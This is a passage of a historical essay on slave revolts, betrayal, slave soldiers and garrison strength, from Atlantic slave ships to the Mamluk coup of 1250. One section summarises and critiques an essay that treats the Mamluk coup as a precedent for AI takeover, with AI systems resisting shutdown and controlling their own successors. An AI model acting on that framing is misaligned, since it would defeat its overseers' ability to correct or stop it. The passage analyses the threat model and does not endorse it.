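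The records may also leave out many revolts. PsyPost gives 2 percent as the most reliable estimate of how many voyages had a revolt, or about 120 voyages in this sample. Other estimates are far higher. In one well-documented set of 55 Dutch voyages, a revolt was recorded on a fifth of them. Captains had reason to keep quiet, because planters paid less for people known to have rebelled. They could hide a brief struggle more easily than the loss of a ship, so if small crews lost their ships more often, revolts on small ships would appear in the records more often.

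The claim about language has a different weakness. A plot needed only a few people who trusted and understood one another, and almost any ship would have carried such a group. Others could join when they saw the fighting, even if they spoke another language. A shared language would have been more useful for keeping a large group together after the first few minutes.

Marcum and Skarbek's conclusion about African conditions conflicts with the work of the economic historian David Richardson. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarises his study of records from more than 27,000 voyages. He counted 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860, and 93 attacks from the shore by apparently free Africans. Ninety percent of the shipboard revolts happened in or near the eighteenth century, when he estimates that as many as one ship in ten may have had a revolt. Captives from Senegambia,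 the region around the Senegal and Gambia rivers, appear to have been especially likely to rebel.

In *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2017), Richardson argues that failures in how Europeans ran their ships cannot explain the regional differences in revolts. He suggests that after 1750 slave traders in Senegambia traded more intensively in coastal areas instead of moving inland. This may have weakened political order there and led Africans to sell domestic slaves and others whom custom had previously protected.

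Both accounts could be partly right. People sold in breach of custom may have been angrier, and captives taken from a small area were more likely to know one another's languages. If ships leaving Senegambia also tended to carry fewer people, region and group size would be hard to separate. Wherever they came from, rebels had a better chance of getting away near land. Slavery and Remembrance, an online guide to the history of the slave trade, describes the wait on the African coast as a dangerous time for crews, when captives could still see land. The captives on the *Clare* rose about ten leagues out, seized the gunpowder and firearms, ran the ship ashore and escaped. In mid-ocean they would have had to sail the ship home. More revolts near the coast therefore need not mean that captives had become better at cooperating.

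### Who resisted on St. Croix?

Rönnbäck, Theodoridis and Galli (2025), in *Unsettling the Slave Master*, studied individuals using an unusually detailed 1846 census of the Danish island of St. Croix, which listed 16,480 enslaved people. Masters had to report whether each person had ever been punished for a crime and describe his or her "moral character". They answered the punishment question for only 4,176 people, of whom 209 had been punished.

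About 8 percent of the men in this group had been punished, compared with 2 percent of the women. After adjusting for age, occupation and other characteristics, Rönnbäck and colleagues found that a man's odds of having been punished were about four and a half times a woman's. They think women may have resisted just as much but in ways that were harder to detect. Masters more often called women lazy and men "meddling". Married people were less likely to be described badly, but no less likely to have been punished. People born in Africa were no more likely than creoles to have been described badly or punished.

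The 2025 article found no clear association between the number of slaves on an estate and resistance. An earlier version of the research, *Slavery, Resistance and Repression*, had suggested that resistance might have been more likely on small estates because people there trusted one another more.

This does little to refute Marcum and Skarbek, because most of the acts that masters reported needed no cooperation, so free riding could not have hindered them. Masters gave the offence in only 36 cases, of which half were thefts, seven were escapes and seven were insubordination. The census also leaves out people the authorities had executed or deported, who probably included some of the most determined rebels.

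Two years later, slaves on the island rose and won their freedom. Rönnbäck and colleagues looked up how masters had described seven of the leaders. Four had been described favourably. John Gottliff, known as Budhoe, had an "indifferent" character according to his master. Two others may have had bad descriptions, but shared names make it hard to be sure. Watching for troublemakers would not have exposed most of these men, so the authorities depended on informers.

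### The arithmetic of betrayal

An informer could do far more damage than a free rider, who only left the rebels one fighter short. Freedom won by revolt would go to everyone, but a master could free or pay an informer individually. Some people informed out of fear, over a quarrel, or because they believed the plan would get their friends killed.

Suppose each plotter has the same chance p of informing and decides independently. The chance that none of n plotters informs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one betrayal is

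1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of plotters | Chance of betrayal if each has a 2% chance of informing | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 35 | 51% | 3% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 63% |

The 2 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. For 200 plotters to have an even chance of keeping their secret, no more than about one person in 290 could be willing to inform. Delay also raises the risk. If 2 percent is each person's monthly risk of informing, 35 plotters who wait three months have an 88 percent chance of betrayal.

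But plotters did not decide independently. They might all come from one close community or all be near strangers. Suppose that half of all plots consist of people who would never inform and the other half of people who each have a 4 percent chance of informing. The average chance per person is still 2 percent, but the chance that a plot of 200 is betrayed falls from 98 percent to about 50 percent. Large plots are much safer when their members tend to be loyal or disloyal together. This may partly explain why so many plotters recruited among people from the same part of Africa or the same congregation.

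An informer could be someone outside the plot, even a free person. According to the historian Waldemar Westergard, a free black man's prompt action thwarted a threatened rising on St. Croix in 1746. Every attempt to recruit someone created a possible informer, whether or not that person agreed to join.

### Three betrayed plots

In Antigua in 1736, the authorities concluded that slaves planned to blow up the island's leading whites at a ball on 11 October. They identified the leaders as Court, a man from the Gold Coast, and Tomboy, a carpenter born on the island. The hosts postponed the ball to 30 October after a death in the governor's family, and magistrates uncovered the plan before then. The authorities executed 88 people, most by burning. Much of the evidence came from frightened suspects, so Sharples's warning about confessions applies, and the size of the plot is uncertain.

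Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith, planned to march on Richmond, Virginia, on the night of 30 August 1800. He and his allies had recruited widely among skilled workers, boatmen and churchgoers. On the day of the march, two slaves, Tom and Pharoah, told their master about the plan, and he warned the governor. A storm then flooded the roads and bridges, so the rebels couldn't assemble. Virginia hanged about 26 people, including Gabriel. The state later bought the two informers and freed them.

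In Charleston in May 1822, a man on the waterfront tried to recruit a house servant named Peter Prioleau to what became known as the Vesey conspiracy. Prioleau asked a free man of colour for advice, who urged him to tell his master. A second slave, George Wilson, who led a class in the city's African church, later gave the authorities more details. The state freed Prioleau and gave him a yearly pension. The authorities eventually arrested 131 people. If all of them had really been plotters, each with a 2 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one would inform would have been about 93 percent. Some historians doubt that the conspiracy existed, and they would say that most of those arrested had nothing to betray.

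Gabriel planned the most ambitious surprise and came closest to his chosen date, but he needed a large force to gather in one place on one night. Anyone who learned of the plan could ruin it with a single conversation. The organisers of any such plot had to recruit more people to persuade the doubtful that they would not be alone, but each new recruit made betrayal more likely.

### Samuel Sharpe's network

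The organisers of the Jamaican rising of 1831 partly overcame this problem. Their leader, Samuel Sharpe, was an enslaved Baptist deacon. Tribune's *Jamaica’s Christmas Rebellion* (2021) explains that his position let him move around the island and organise secretly after prayer meetings. He appointed other literate slaves on several estates as military commanders, and news passed between plantations through what people called the slave grapevine.

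After the prayer meeting, ordinary worshippers could go home while Sharpe spoke to people he had chosen. He told them the king had freed them, and asked them to swear on the Bible not to work after Christmas unless their masters paid them. The Baptists already had local leaders who visited members and knew which were reliable, so Sharpe didn't have to build a new organisation. The prayer meetings also gave slaves from different estates a reason to meet.

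He also asked most people only to stop working, which was risky but less dangerous than an attack. A striker who believed that the law had freed him might expect to survive. In Granovetter's terms, a strike could draw in people whose thresholds were much too high for an armed rising. A smaller group prepared to fight. On 27 December rebels set fire to Kensington estate, on high ground above Montego Bay, and the flames were visible for miles. Many thousands of people joined the strike or the fighting that followed.

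Many whites had heard about the strike beforehand. Magistrates and missionaries had heard before Christmas that slaves expected to be free, and on the day of the Kensington fire the missionary William Knibb was telling a congregation that the king had not freed the slaves. The strike could still go ahead because an informer who reported that people were talking about freedom and would stop work after the holiday gave the masters no single meeting place to surround.

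Evidence from Jamaica also suggests that organisation mattered more than unusual suffering. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* reports that rates of running away and of convictions in slave courts held steady across the island in the 1820s, and were usually below average on the estates in Hanover and St. James that later rebelled. The paper links the revolt to a particular local style of missionary work, and finds no sign that treatment had become harsher or that popular resistance had been building for years.

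Religious meetings did not ensure that a plot would reach open revolt, since Gabriel's recruiters and the accused in Charleston had used them too. Jamaica differed in having a much smaller white population, a widely believed rumour and a plan whose first step, a strike, did not depend on surprise. The comparison is also uneven, because historians remember Sharpe for a plan that reached open revolt, while a similar network whose strike never began would be hard to find in the records. Sharpe's network got the revolt started, but colonial forces put it down within weeks and hanged him in May 1832. The revolt may still have helped to hasten abolition.

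### Oaths, cells and the round robin

Oaths were the most widespread way for captives to deal with doubts about one another. In Antigua, witnesses described plotters drinking rum mixed with dirt from graves and the blood of a cockerel. People who believed in the oath's power feared supernatural punishment if they broke it. Swearing to rebel was also a capital crime, so anyone who did it in front of the others gave them reason to believe that he meant it.

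Leeson describes a written equivalent that British merchant sailors used, called the round robin. The sailors drew two circles on a large sheet of paper, one inside the other. They wrote their complaint or plan in the inner circle and signed in the ring around it. The first four men signed at the four compass points, and the others filled the spaces between them. Nathaniel Uring, a captain who faced a round robin, explained that with this arrangement "no one can be said to be first".

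The round robin, a paper that sailors signed in a circle, dealt with both their doubts about each other and the danger of leading. Each sailor could see who else had agreed, and because signing was dangerous, a signature showed that the signer was serious. On the *Abington* in 1719, two mutineers tried to recruit a sailor who didn't trust the ship's cooper, and told him to draw up a round robin that everyone would sign. Because the names were in a circle, the last signer couldn't claim that the others had pressured him. If the captain found the paper, he couldn't use the order of names to identify the ringleader, so the expected punishment for leading fell to about the same as for following.

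A round robin, signed in a circle so that no name came first, did not remove all the danger. When Uring heard that his crew was preparing one, he searched their chests and beat a man he suspected until blood ran down his face. Someone also had to suggest the paper before there were other signatures to hide among, and Leeson attributes this first step to unusually committed people who would speak out despite the risk. The circle hid the leader from a captain who had only the document, but a signer who turned informer could still name the man who had brought it round.

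Leeson thinks the round robin worked best in small groups, where everyone could sign at once. A typical 200-ton merchant ship carried 13 to 17 men, including officers. Sailors also had advantages that slaves lacked. They ate and slept apart from the officers and could often guess who would inform, such as the steward and the surgeon. A captain who locked up one sailor might lose a tenth of his workforce. Even so, successful mutinies were rare, and Leeson found little sign of round robins outside Europe. Few slaves could write, and a list of names would have helped magistrates identify the conspirators.

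Plotters could instead divide into cells, small groups whose members know only one another. Cells can limit how much an informer knows, but they do not reduce the chance that someone will inform. If 200 plotters each have a 2 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 98 percent however they are arranged. With twenty cells of ten, each cell has an 82 percent chance of containing no informer, so on average about sixteen would remain intact. That advantage disappears if the authorities capture someone who links the cells and torture him for names. Even an informer who knows no names can warn the masters, who can then call out the militia.

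A late warning to the authorities could harm a revolt almost as much as an early one. In Salvador, Brazil, African Muslims planned a rising for dawn on 25 January 1835, near the end of Ramadan. They had met in small groups to pray and study Arabic, which few officials could read. Word reached the authorities the night before. When a patrol came to search a house, the rebels inside rushed out and began the revolt hours early. Several hundred people fought in the streets, but others who had expected to join them in the morning never had the chance.

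People who had never met a plotter could act together on the same news. Sailors, many of them black, carried reports of revolts, wars and antislavery debates from port to port, and boatmen and market women took them inland. A rumour of emancipation could set off a rising that had no membership list for an informer to hand over. In December 1822, a few months after the executions in Charleston, South Carolina's legislators responded to this danger by ordering sheriffs to jail free black sailors for as long as their ships were in port.

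## Did military skill and access to arms matter more than mass?

Captives who overcame their doubts and avoided betrayal still had to fight, and few plantation labourers had weapons or training in using them. In August 1823, about two thousand rebels in Demerara, most armed with cutlasses or blades fixed to poles, faced a few hundred soldiers and militiamen at the Bachelor's Adventure plantation. The troops opened fire, killed more than a hundred people and suffered almost no losses.

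If the rebels at Bachelor's Adventure lost because they lacked arms and training, trained fighters should have done better. Captives who had been soldiers before their enslavement did hold out longer and win more battles, but they usually lost in the end. By contrast, some of the slaves whom states employed as soldiers took over those states.

### Spartacus, 73–71 BC

In 73 BC about two hundred gladiators planned to escape from a training school at Capua, south of Rome. Someone informed on them, according to Plutarch's *Life of Crassus*, but seventy-eight got out with cleavers and spits from a kitchen. On the road they seized wagons carrying gladiators' weapons. One of their leaders was Spartacus, a Thracian who had served as a soldier with the Romans, according to Appian.

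Rome first sent three thousand men, who trapped the fugitives on Mount Vesuvius by guarding the only path down. The gladiators twisted wild vines into ladders, climbed down the cliffs and captured the Roman camp. Victories brought them better weapons and more recruits, including herdsmen who were used to rough country. Appian puts the army at 70,000 people early on and 120,000 later, though both figures are probably too high. In 72 BC the rebels beat both of Rome's consuls and then the governor of northern Italy.

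A few dozen trained men made this possible. They won the first fights at close quarters, captured equipment for recruits, and could teach them how to use it. But the rebels disagreed about where to go. One consul destroyed a large contingent under Crixus, another gladiator, after it separated from the main army. Plutarch says Spartacus wanted to cross the Alps so that his followers could go home, but that they were too confident to listen. The army turned south again and tried to reach Sicily, but the pirates Spartacus had paid for passage sailed away without him.

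Rome could lose several armies and raise another, even with many of its best troops abroad. Marcus Crassus took command of about eight legions and destroyed the main rebel army in 71 BC. In Lanchester's equations, training raises r, the rate at which each rebel puts enemies out of action. But the equations assume that neither side gets reinforcements, and Rome kept adding soldiers, which increased M.

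### African soldiers in Jamaica, 1760–61

Many of the people whom traders shipped to the Americas were prisoners of war, so plantations held trained soldiers. In *Tacky's Revolt*, Brown (2020) argues that the Jamaican risings of 1760–61 were a war, and that historians miss the rebels' strategy and aims when they treat the risings as a more violent form of sabotage, like breaking tools. He sees the risings as part of four wars at once: an extension of wars in Africa, a war between black slaves and white slaveholders, a fight among black people over territory and who belonged, and a battle in the Seven Years' War between Britain and its European rivals.

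Most of the organisers were Coromantees, the colonists' name for people from the Gold Coast in West Africa. One leader, Apongo, had been a military commander there and a guest of John Cope, the chief agent at Britain's main fort. Slavers captured Apongo in the 1740s. A naval captain named Arthur Forrest acquired him, renamed him Wager after his own warship, and sent him to an estate he owned in Jamaica. Cope, who had retired to Jamaica, sometimes entertained Wager at weekends and hinted that someone would buy his freedom and send him home. After Cope died in 1756, Wager began to plan a war.

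On the night of 7 April 1760, rebels under Tacky, who had reportedly been a chief in Africa, captured Fort Haldane on Jamaica's north coast and took about forty muskets and several barrels of gunpowder. Soldiers, militia and maroons hunted them, and a maroon marksman soon killed Tacky. A larger rising began in the west of the island in late May. The rebels there built a mountain stronghold for more than a thousand men, women and children, and drove off the militia's first attack. A stronger force that included regular troops and maroons then took it. Smaller groups kept fighting, and the last of the risings ended in October 1761.

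The evidence for the rebels' training is mostly indirect. Observers inferred it from the rebels' tactics, and the evidence for Wager's African career is a brief entry in an overseer's diary. But the course of the fighting is consistent with training. Brown counts more than a thousand rebels, who killed sixty whites and fought on and off for eighteen months. In 1831 tens of thousands of Jamaican slaves, mostly born on the island, joined Sharpe's strike and revolt. They killed about fourteen whites, and the authorities defeated them within weeks. Many of them had only meant to stop work, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, if either revolt hastened abolition, it was the one in 1831, which had far more people but less experienced fighters.

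Military experience also divided the rebels, because some had fought on opposite sides in Africa. Other black Jamaicans stayed out of the revolt or helped the British. Some of the troops sent against the rebels were experienced too, having fought in Quebec, Senegal, Martinique or Guadeloupe. Brown thinks the balance of forces doomed the rebels from the start, though they couldn't have known it.

### How Egypt's sultans made slave soldiers

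Rulers in the Muslim states of the Middle East bought slaves in order to arm them. The word "mamluk" means "one owned", and usually referred to a slave whom a ruler or commander had trained for war. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* connects the practice to early civil wars in which free troops often changed sides. The future caliph al-Mutasim saw his brother's forces desert when his brother began to lose. Slave soldiers were supposed to be more loyal, because their training bound them closely to their master and to one another.

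*The Training of Mamluks*, a translated passage by the early fifteenth-century Egyptian scholar al-Maqrīzī, is the fullest description of the training. He was looking back at the barracks of a period after the coup, and he may have idealised them. Traders supplied only young boys. The sultan sent each boy to the barracks of his own people, where a eunuch took charge of him. A teacher came every day to instruct the boys in the Quran, writing, prayer and law. When they were old enough, they learned archery and how to fight with a lance on horseback. They had to sleep in the barracks every night, and supervisors questioned them about their movements and severely punished any breach of the rules. Those who finished the training became free and took posts in the army or government, and the best became amirs, or commanders.

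Rulers kept mamluks apart from civilians so that they would depend on their master. Petry argues in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that the isolation also taught them to look down on civilians and fear them. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste that deserved a large share of the state's money for protecting the state. In some earlier states, slave soldiers had already reduced the ruler to a figurehead.

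Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan who created the Bahriyya regiment, had reason to know that mamluks could turn on their masters. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev 2023) recounts that most of his own mamluks deserted him shortly before he came to power. In 1240 another mamluk corps helped to overthrow his brother, the sultan of Egypt, and invited al-Salih to replace him. He soon arrested the plotters and gave their land revenues to his own mamluks. Petry says that he imported more than a thousand mamluks from the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas as a bodyguard. He housed them on the Nile, and several of their units became known as the Bahriyya, "of the river".

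The exact size of the Bahriyya regiment is unknown. Chroniclers say that al-Salih bought 400, 500 or 1,000 men in about 1230, a decade before he ruled Egypt, but Lev doubts that these men were the Bahriyya. Lev calls the regiment a small corps and thinks later writers' claim that it made up most of the army is untenable.

### The coup of 1250

King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249 and took the port of Damietta. Al-Salih was already seriously ill, and he died on 23 November at al-Mansura, where his army was facing the crusaders. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had been his slave, kept the death secret with the help of the eunuch in charge of the Bahriyya. They and others in the inner circle gave temporary command to an experienced amir, Fakhr al-Din, and sent for al-Salih's son Turanshah, who was in what is now south-eastern Turkey.

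In February 1250 crusader cavalry under King Louis's brother broke into al-Mansura, and Fakhr al-Din died in the fighting. In the usual account, which *Mamluks vs Crusaders* (2020) follows, the heavily armed Bahriyya met the attackers in the main square and defeated them. Lev is less sure that the regiment decided the battle. That claim comes from the chronicler Ibn Wasil, who wanted to present the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs. Another chronicler of the time doesn't say who turned the battle, and describes horsemen who scattered through the streets and markets before they died. Either way, the Egyptians later destroyed the retreating army and captured Louis.

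Turanshah had arrived by then and claimed the victory. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) describes how he used it to give high offices to the followers he had brought with him and dismiss his father's most trusted commanders. He threatened Shajar al-Durr over money and jewels, and withheld the city of Alexandria, which he had promised to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya. When drunk, he reportedly cut the tops off candles with his sword and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. He was about to conclude a deal with Louis that would free him to purge his father's men. Meanwhile, he had gathered many of the people he was threatening in one military camp, far from Cairo.

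On 2 May, as Turanshah left a banquet, a mamluk named Baybars struck him with a sword. The wound was slight, and Baybars panicked and ran. Some people suggested an outside assassin, but the sultan publicly blamed the Bahriyya, which left them little choice but to kill him. They surrounded the wooden tower where he had taken refuge and threatened to burn it. He called to his other troops for help, but nobody came. He climbed down after Aqtay gave him assurances, then ran for the Nile, where Baybars killed him.

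El-Merheb suspects that more people were involved than this standard version suggests. A less-used chronicle mentions twenty-three conspirators, some from outside the Bahriyya. It also says that sergeants of the halqa, elite regular regiments, calmed their angry soldiers by telling them the attack was for the best. Husam al-Din, a veteran commander whom Turanshah had just dismissed, had cavalry nearby but did nothing effective to help him.

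The mamluks and al-Salih's other commanders first chose Shajar al-Durr as sultan, rather than a mamluk, because she was al-Salih's widow and had helped to run his state. After more senior men declined, Aybak, another of al-Salih's former mamluks, became her commander-in-chief. The new government recovered Damietta within days and released Louis for a ransom. Aybak married Shajar al-Durr that July, and a six-year-old prince of the old dynasty became nominal ruler. Officials issued documents in the boy's name and Aybak's until Aybak imprisoned him.

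The Bahriyya soon split. In 1254 Aybak had Aqtay killed, and most of the regiment fled to Syria. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak murdered in 1257 and died soon afterwards. Baybars returned to Egypt, killed the next strong ruler in 1260 and became sultan. Despite this infighting, mamluks still ruled Egypt and Syria until 1517.

### Why so few people were enough

Plantation rebels had to defeat militias across a whole colony and then hold the land against reinforcements. The mamluks at Turanshah's camp only had to kill one man and persuade the other commanders to accept it. Tax collectors, judges and regular soldiers could carry on as before under a new sultan. The figureheads helped with this by giving officials and rival commanders a familiar name to obey while the people holding power changed.

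Bystanders also helped the mamluks. In Berbice, people who hid in the woods left the rebels with fewer fighters, but at Turanshah's camp, every commander who hesitated made the sultan easier to kill. His soldiers faced the same doubt that had kept slaves from rebelling, since the Bahriyya might kill anyone who rode to the rescue alone.

The mamluks had much less reason to hold back. They already lived and trained together, so they didn't have to recruit strangers in secret. The sultan's threat also made waiting dangerous. In the earlier example of two doubtful sailors, each had to be more than 55 percent sure the other would join before rebelling was the better choice. Suppose a coming purge makes staying out worth −8 instead of 1. If rebelling together is still worth 10 and rebelling alone −10, the threshold falls to (−8 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative,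 but a threat to a whole regiment can unite it more than years of secret organising. A purge would also reach people who had stayed out of the plot, so they couldn't count on being safe if they left the risk to others.

### Ilorin, 1817

Slave soldiers also helped bring down Oyo, a powerful slave-trading kingdom in what is now south-western Nigeria. *Estimating conditional probabilities of historical migrations in the transatlantic slave trade* (Wiens, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2020) dates the end of Oyo's stability to an uprising of Muslim slaves at Ilorin in 1817. The kingdom's main provincial army was based at Ilorin and consisted largely of enslaved Hausa from the north.

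The rebels had the support of Afonja, the commander at Ilorin, who was in revolt against Oyo's king and encouraged Muslim slaves to join him. As in Egypt, the armed men outlasted the patron who had relied on them. Afonja later lost control of his new army, which killed him in the 1820s, and Ilorin became an emirate within the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state to the north.

The rising was only one cause of Oyo's collapse. Internal crises, religious war and invasions from almost every direction followed, and the kingdom broke up gradually over the next two decades. Slavery continued after the slaves' victory. During the collapse, armies routinely enslaved the people they conquered, and Wiens and colleagues cite an estimate that ships carried 121,000 captives away from the region between 1817 and 1836.

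### Were the mamluks too privileged to count?

Mamluks became free when they finished their training, and many grew rich. They had far more to lose than a cane cutter and far better means of fighting. One could reasonably object that the Mamluk takeover of 1250 was a palace coup by favoured officers and has little to do with slave revolts.

Their freedom was less complete than this suggests. When Aqtay married into the ruling family of a Syrian city, people were amazed because he was a mamluk. Lev recounts another case in which a senior amir discovered shortly before he died that nobody had formally freed him, and the sultan had to buy him to free him. Status also varied among mamluks. Yosef's *El término mamlūk y la condición de esclavo durante el sultanato mameluco* (2013) finds that enslavement later became more of a formality for Turks whose families had sold them, while contemporaries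 saw the Christian war captives among the mamluks as "more slaves". El-Merheb reports that Turanshah had imprisoned Baybars's master and confiscated his mamluks, including Baybars.

The Bahriyya fit the definition of subordinated agents because the sultan could dismiss, transfer or kill them. The objection is stronger about their aims, since they wanted to keep their positions and went on buying boys once in power. Their victory is good evidence of what armed subordinates can do from inside a state, but little evidence of how unarmed labourers could have won their freedom.

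### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI takeover

A recent essay, *al-Mamluk Takeover*, presents the coup as a precedent for AI systems seizing power from the people who built them. It starts from the principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates work cannot be sure that the agent will keep pursuing the same goals. The essay treats the mamluks' long training as an early attempt at alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its makers intend. As further safeguards, rulers barred a mamluk's sons from becoming mamluks and reclaimed his land grant for the state when he died.

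According to the essay, the Bahriyya obeyed at first and gained influence as the sultan came to depend on them. They acted when a war and a disputed succession had weakened the state and Turanshah threatened to remove them, which the essay compares to an AI system facing shutdown. By the late thirteenth century, the Mamluks also controlled the purchase and training of their own successors. The essay likens this to an AI system that can copy and improve itself without human help. It concludes that good behaviour at the start doesn't guarantee loyalty later, and that a takeover wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, since the Mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and act together in a crisis.

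The history supports some of this, especially the effect of the threatened purge. But the essay makes the betrayal look more sudden than it was. Mamluks had already deserted al-Salih and helped to depose his brother, so al-Salih was relying on a kind of soldier known to be disloyal. The essay also calls the coup elegant, although the first attacker ran away and the rest may have improvised. And the Bahriyya's unity, which is central to the comparison, lasted less than four years.

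The essay ends hopefully, noting that Cairo prospered under the Mamluks and that they stopped the Mongol advance. Online commenters disputed whether AI rule would turn out as well. One argued that the Mamluks had practical reasons to keep their society flourishing, whereas AI systems that could do all the work would no longer need people, so people would do well only if the systems cared about them for their own sake. Another pointed out that the Mamluks had to train many soldiers because one person can do a limited amount. AI might instead consist of one large model or several rival ones, and a fight between rivals could harm people whichever side won.

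A third reader cited the historian Peter Turchin's view that the Mamluk regime was very stable because it controlled the size of its elite by adjusting how many slaves it bought. The reader thought an AI regime might be as hard to overthrow from within, and might fail only when it ran out of resources. Someone else replied that if machines had used up the available energy, the Earth probably wouldn't be habitable for people either.

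The comparison depends most on access, a step that none of these readers questioned. The Bahriyya were already armed and stood a few yards from the sultan. An AI system built into a government's armed forces might be in a similar position, but one that answers customers' questions would be much more like the labourers at Bachelor's Adventure.

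## Did foreign wars and weak garrisons open the way?

War had brought the Bahriyya and their sultan into the same camp in 1250. Plantation slaves rarely got so close to the people who ruled them, but a foreign war could still help them. It could take soldiers away from the colony, bring in an enemy who wanted the slaves' support, or frighten the masters into arming slaves. War could also fill a colony with soldiers, so the timing of a wartime revolt doesn't show that the war helped it.

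### Why Jamaica stayed quiet

Jamaica used to have a slave revolt every five years or so, according to Waters (2025) in *The Greatest Scoundrels in the Universe*, but it had no major one in the 1790s. This was even though slaves rose in Saint-Domingue, about a hundred miles away, in August 1791. Within weeks Jamaica's slaves were singing songs about the rising, and Adam Williamson, the lieutenant-governor, wrote that "there are numbers who are ripe for any mischief". Colonists usually blamed revolts on new arrivals from Africa, and slave ships landed 25,960 Africans in Jamaica in 1793, compared with 5,703 in 1787.

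Craton thought Africans and creoles in Jamaica were too hostile to each other to unite. *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98* (Geggus, 1978) gives more weight to the size of the garrison. Jamaica had 2,000 regular troops in August 1791, partly because Britain had reinforced it during a dispute with Spain. Saint-Domingue had the same number of troops, but twice as many slaves and almost three times as much territory. Britain sent Jamaica more regiments in 1792, and by early 1793 the garrison had 3,000 troops, nearly double its size five years before.

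Jamaica's Assembly also asked for cavalry. Geggus (1981), in *Jamaica and the Saint Domingue Slave Revolt, 1791-1793*, defends this choice on the grounds that most Jamaicans lived in the plains, where horsemen could move quickly. In Saint-Domingue, rebels easily outran white infantrymen who wore woollen jackets and carried twelve-pound muskets. Paying for the extra troops was also a collective action problem for the masters. The Assembly tried to get them without promising to pay, and smallholders in several parishes protested against the taxes.

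Evidence from Cuba makes Geggus's case much stronger. In the British islands, the wars with France brought exceptionally large garrisons, and slaves there seldom rebelled on their own. In Cuba, garrisons shrank because naval war made it hard for Spain to send replacements. Geggus's *Slave rebellion during the Age of Revolution* reports that rebellion in Cuba increased when the garrison dwindled and tended to fall when Spain reinforced it, as in 1799–1803 and 1813–24. The same wars had opposite effects on troop numbers in the two empires, yet in both places revolts were rarer when there were more troops. Cuba was importing many more Africans after 1795, which could explain a general rise in revolts but not the quieter years during that rise.

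Individual revolts fit the pattern too. The three large British Caribbean revolts of 1816, 1823 and 1831 all came soon after the local garrison had shrunk. The rising in Saint-Domingue came shortly after the authorities deported half of the colony's soldiers. In Virginia, Gabriel planned his march on Richmond while the federal government was reducing its forces at the end of an undeclared war with France.

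In 1776, slaves in the Jamaican parish of Hanover, where they outnumbered white people by at least twenty to one, planned a general rising. Executed Today's *1776 Jamaican slave rebels* (2011) says the authorities discovered the plot after a regiment had left the island but before the planned date. According to *Rebellion, War and the Jamaican Conspiracy of 1776* (2022), Edward Chambers, who owned almost 800 slaves in the parish, learned that someone had ordered an overseer's boy to fill his master's pistols with black sand instead of powder. The authorities executed thirty slaves.

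But a list of revolts that followed troop cuts leaves out the cuts that were not followed by revolts. The troop build-up of the 1790s also cannot explain all of Jamaica's calm, which began earlier. Waters finds no major slave rebellion on the island between the plots of 1776 and 1815. And troop levels seem to have affected mainly whether slaves rebelled, rather than whether they succeeded. The revolts of 1816, 1823 and 1831 began when garrisons were low, but colonial forces still defeated all three.

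### The Christmas plot and the Maroon War

Some Jamaican slaves apparently planned to rise at Christmas 1791. In November, whites heard that blacksmiths were making cutlasses during their dinner break. On the Fairfield plantation, someone cast lead shot in the forge while the white men were away on militia duty. A man from the Gold Coast, who had spent ten years in Jamaica, confessed that the rebels had chosen Christmas and that, if anything prevented it, they would wait until the harvest was over and the ships had left. He had been astonished to see the maroons join the whites when the militia mustered.

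This evidence has the usual weaknesses of confessions and planters' rumours. Investigating committees found many of the stories exaggerated or baseless, and some whites scoffed at the danger. Geggus still thinks Jamaica came closer to revolt than earlier historians realised. The backup date suggests that the plotters were counting the armed men on the island and in its harbours.

The governor declared martial law on 10 December. More than 8,000 militiamen turned out over the holiday, 1,000 of them on horseback, and nobody rose. Britain and France were still at peace, so the soldiers had no foreign enemy to distract them. The militia was four times as large as the garrison and probably did as much to deter the plotters. But calling it out also took white men away from plantations like Fairfield.

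In September 1793, with the war under way, Williamson sent 500 to 600 soldiers from Jamaica to invade Saint-Domingue. Jamaica's maize crop had failed that summer and whites feared famine, but the slaves did not rebel. This is only a weak test of Geggus's explanation, because most of the garrison remained.

The Maroon War began in July 1795. The maroons of Trelawny Town had a treaty with Britain, but they were angry about land and unfair treatment. Some colonists blamed French agents, though Waters reports that most historians have found no sign of any. Lord Balcarres, the new governor, had to recall a regiment bound for Saint-Domingue. About 5,000 soldiers and militiamen then spent months fighting a few hundred maroons, who surrendered and were deported to Nova Scotia in 1796.

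Few slaves rose during the war, even though the troops were busy in the mountains and some of the island's best slave-catchers were fighting the government. Geggus's explanation can account for this, because the war put thousands of armed men on the roads. But the maroons had also spent more than fifty years hunting runaways, and many slaves had no wish to help them. We can't tell from the war which reason mattered more.

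### How many soldiers per thousand people?

Modern armies have tried to work out how many soldiers it takes to control a population. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, studied thirteen historical cases. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), he concluded that success required 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq in 2003, with 25 million people, that would have meant 500,000 soldiers. A looser version of the rule sets the figure at about ten per thousand.

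The table shows this measure for three colonies, based on assumed populations of about 280,000 in Jamaica, 550,000 in Saint-Domingue and 5,300 in Berbice after most of the colonists had fled.

| Place and date | Force | Per thousand people |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, August 1791 | 2,000 regulars | About 4 |
| Jamaica, August 1791 | 2,000 regulars | About 7 |
| Jamaica, Christmas 1791 | 2,000 regulars and 8,000 militia | About 36 |
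| Jamaica, early 1793 | 3,000 regulars | About 11 |
| Berbice, April 1763 | 100 soldiers | About 19 |

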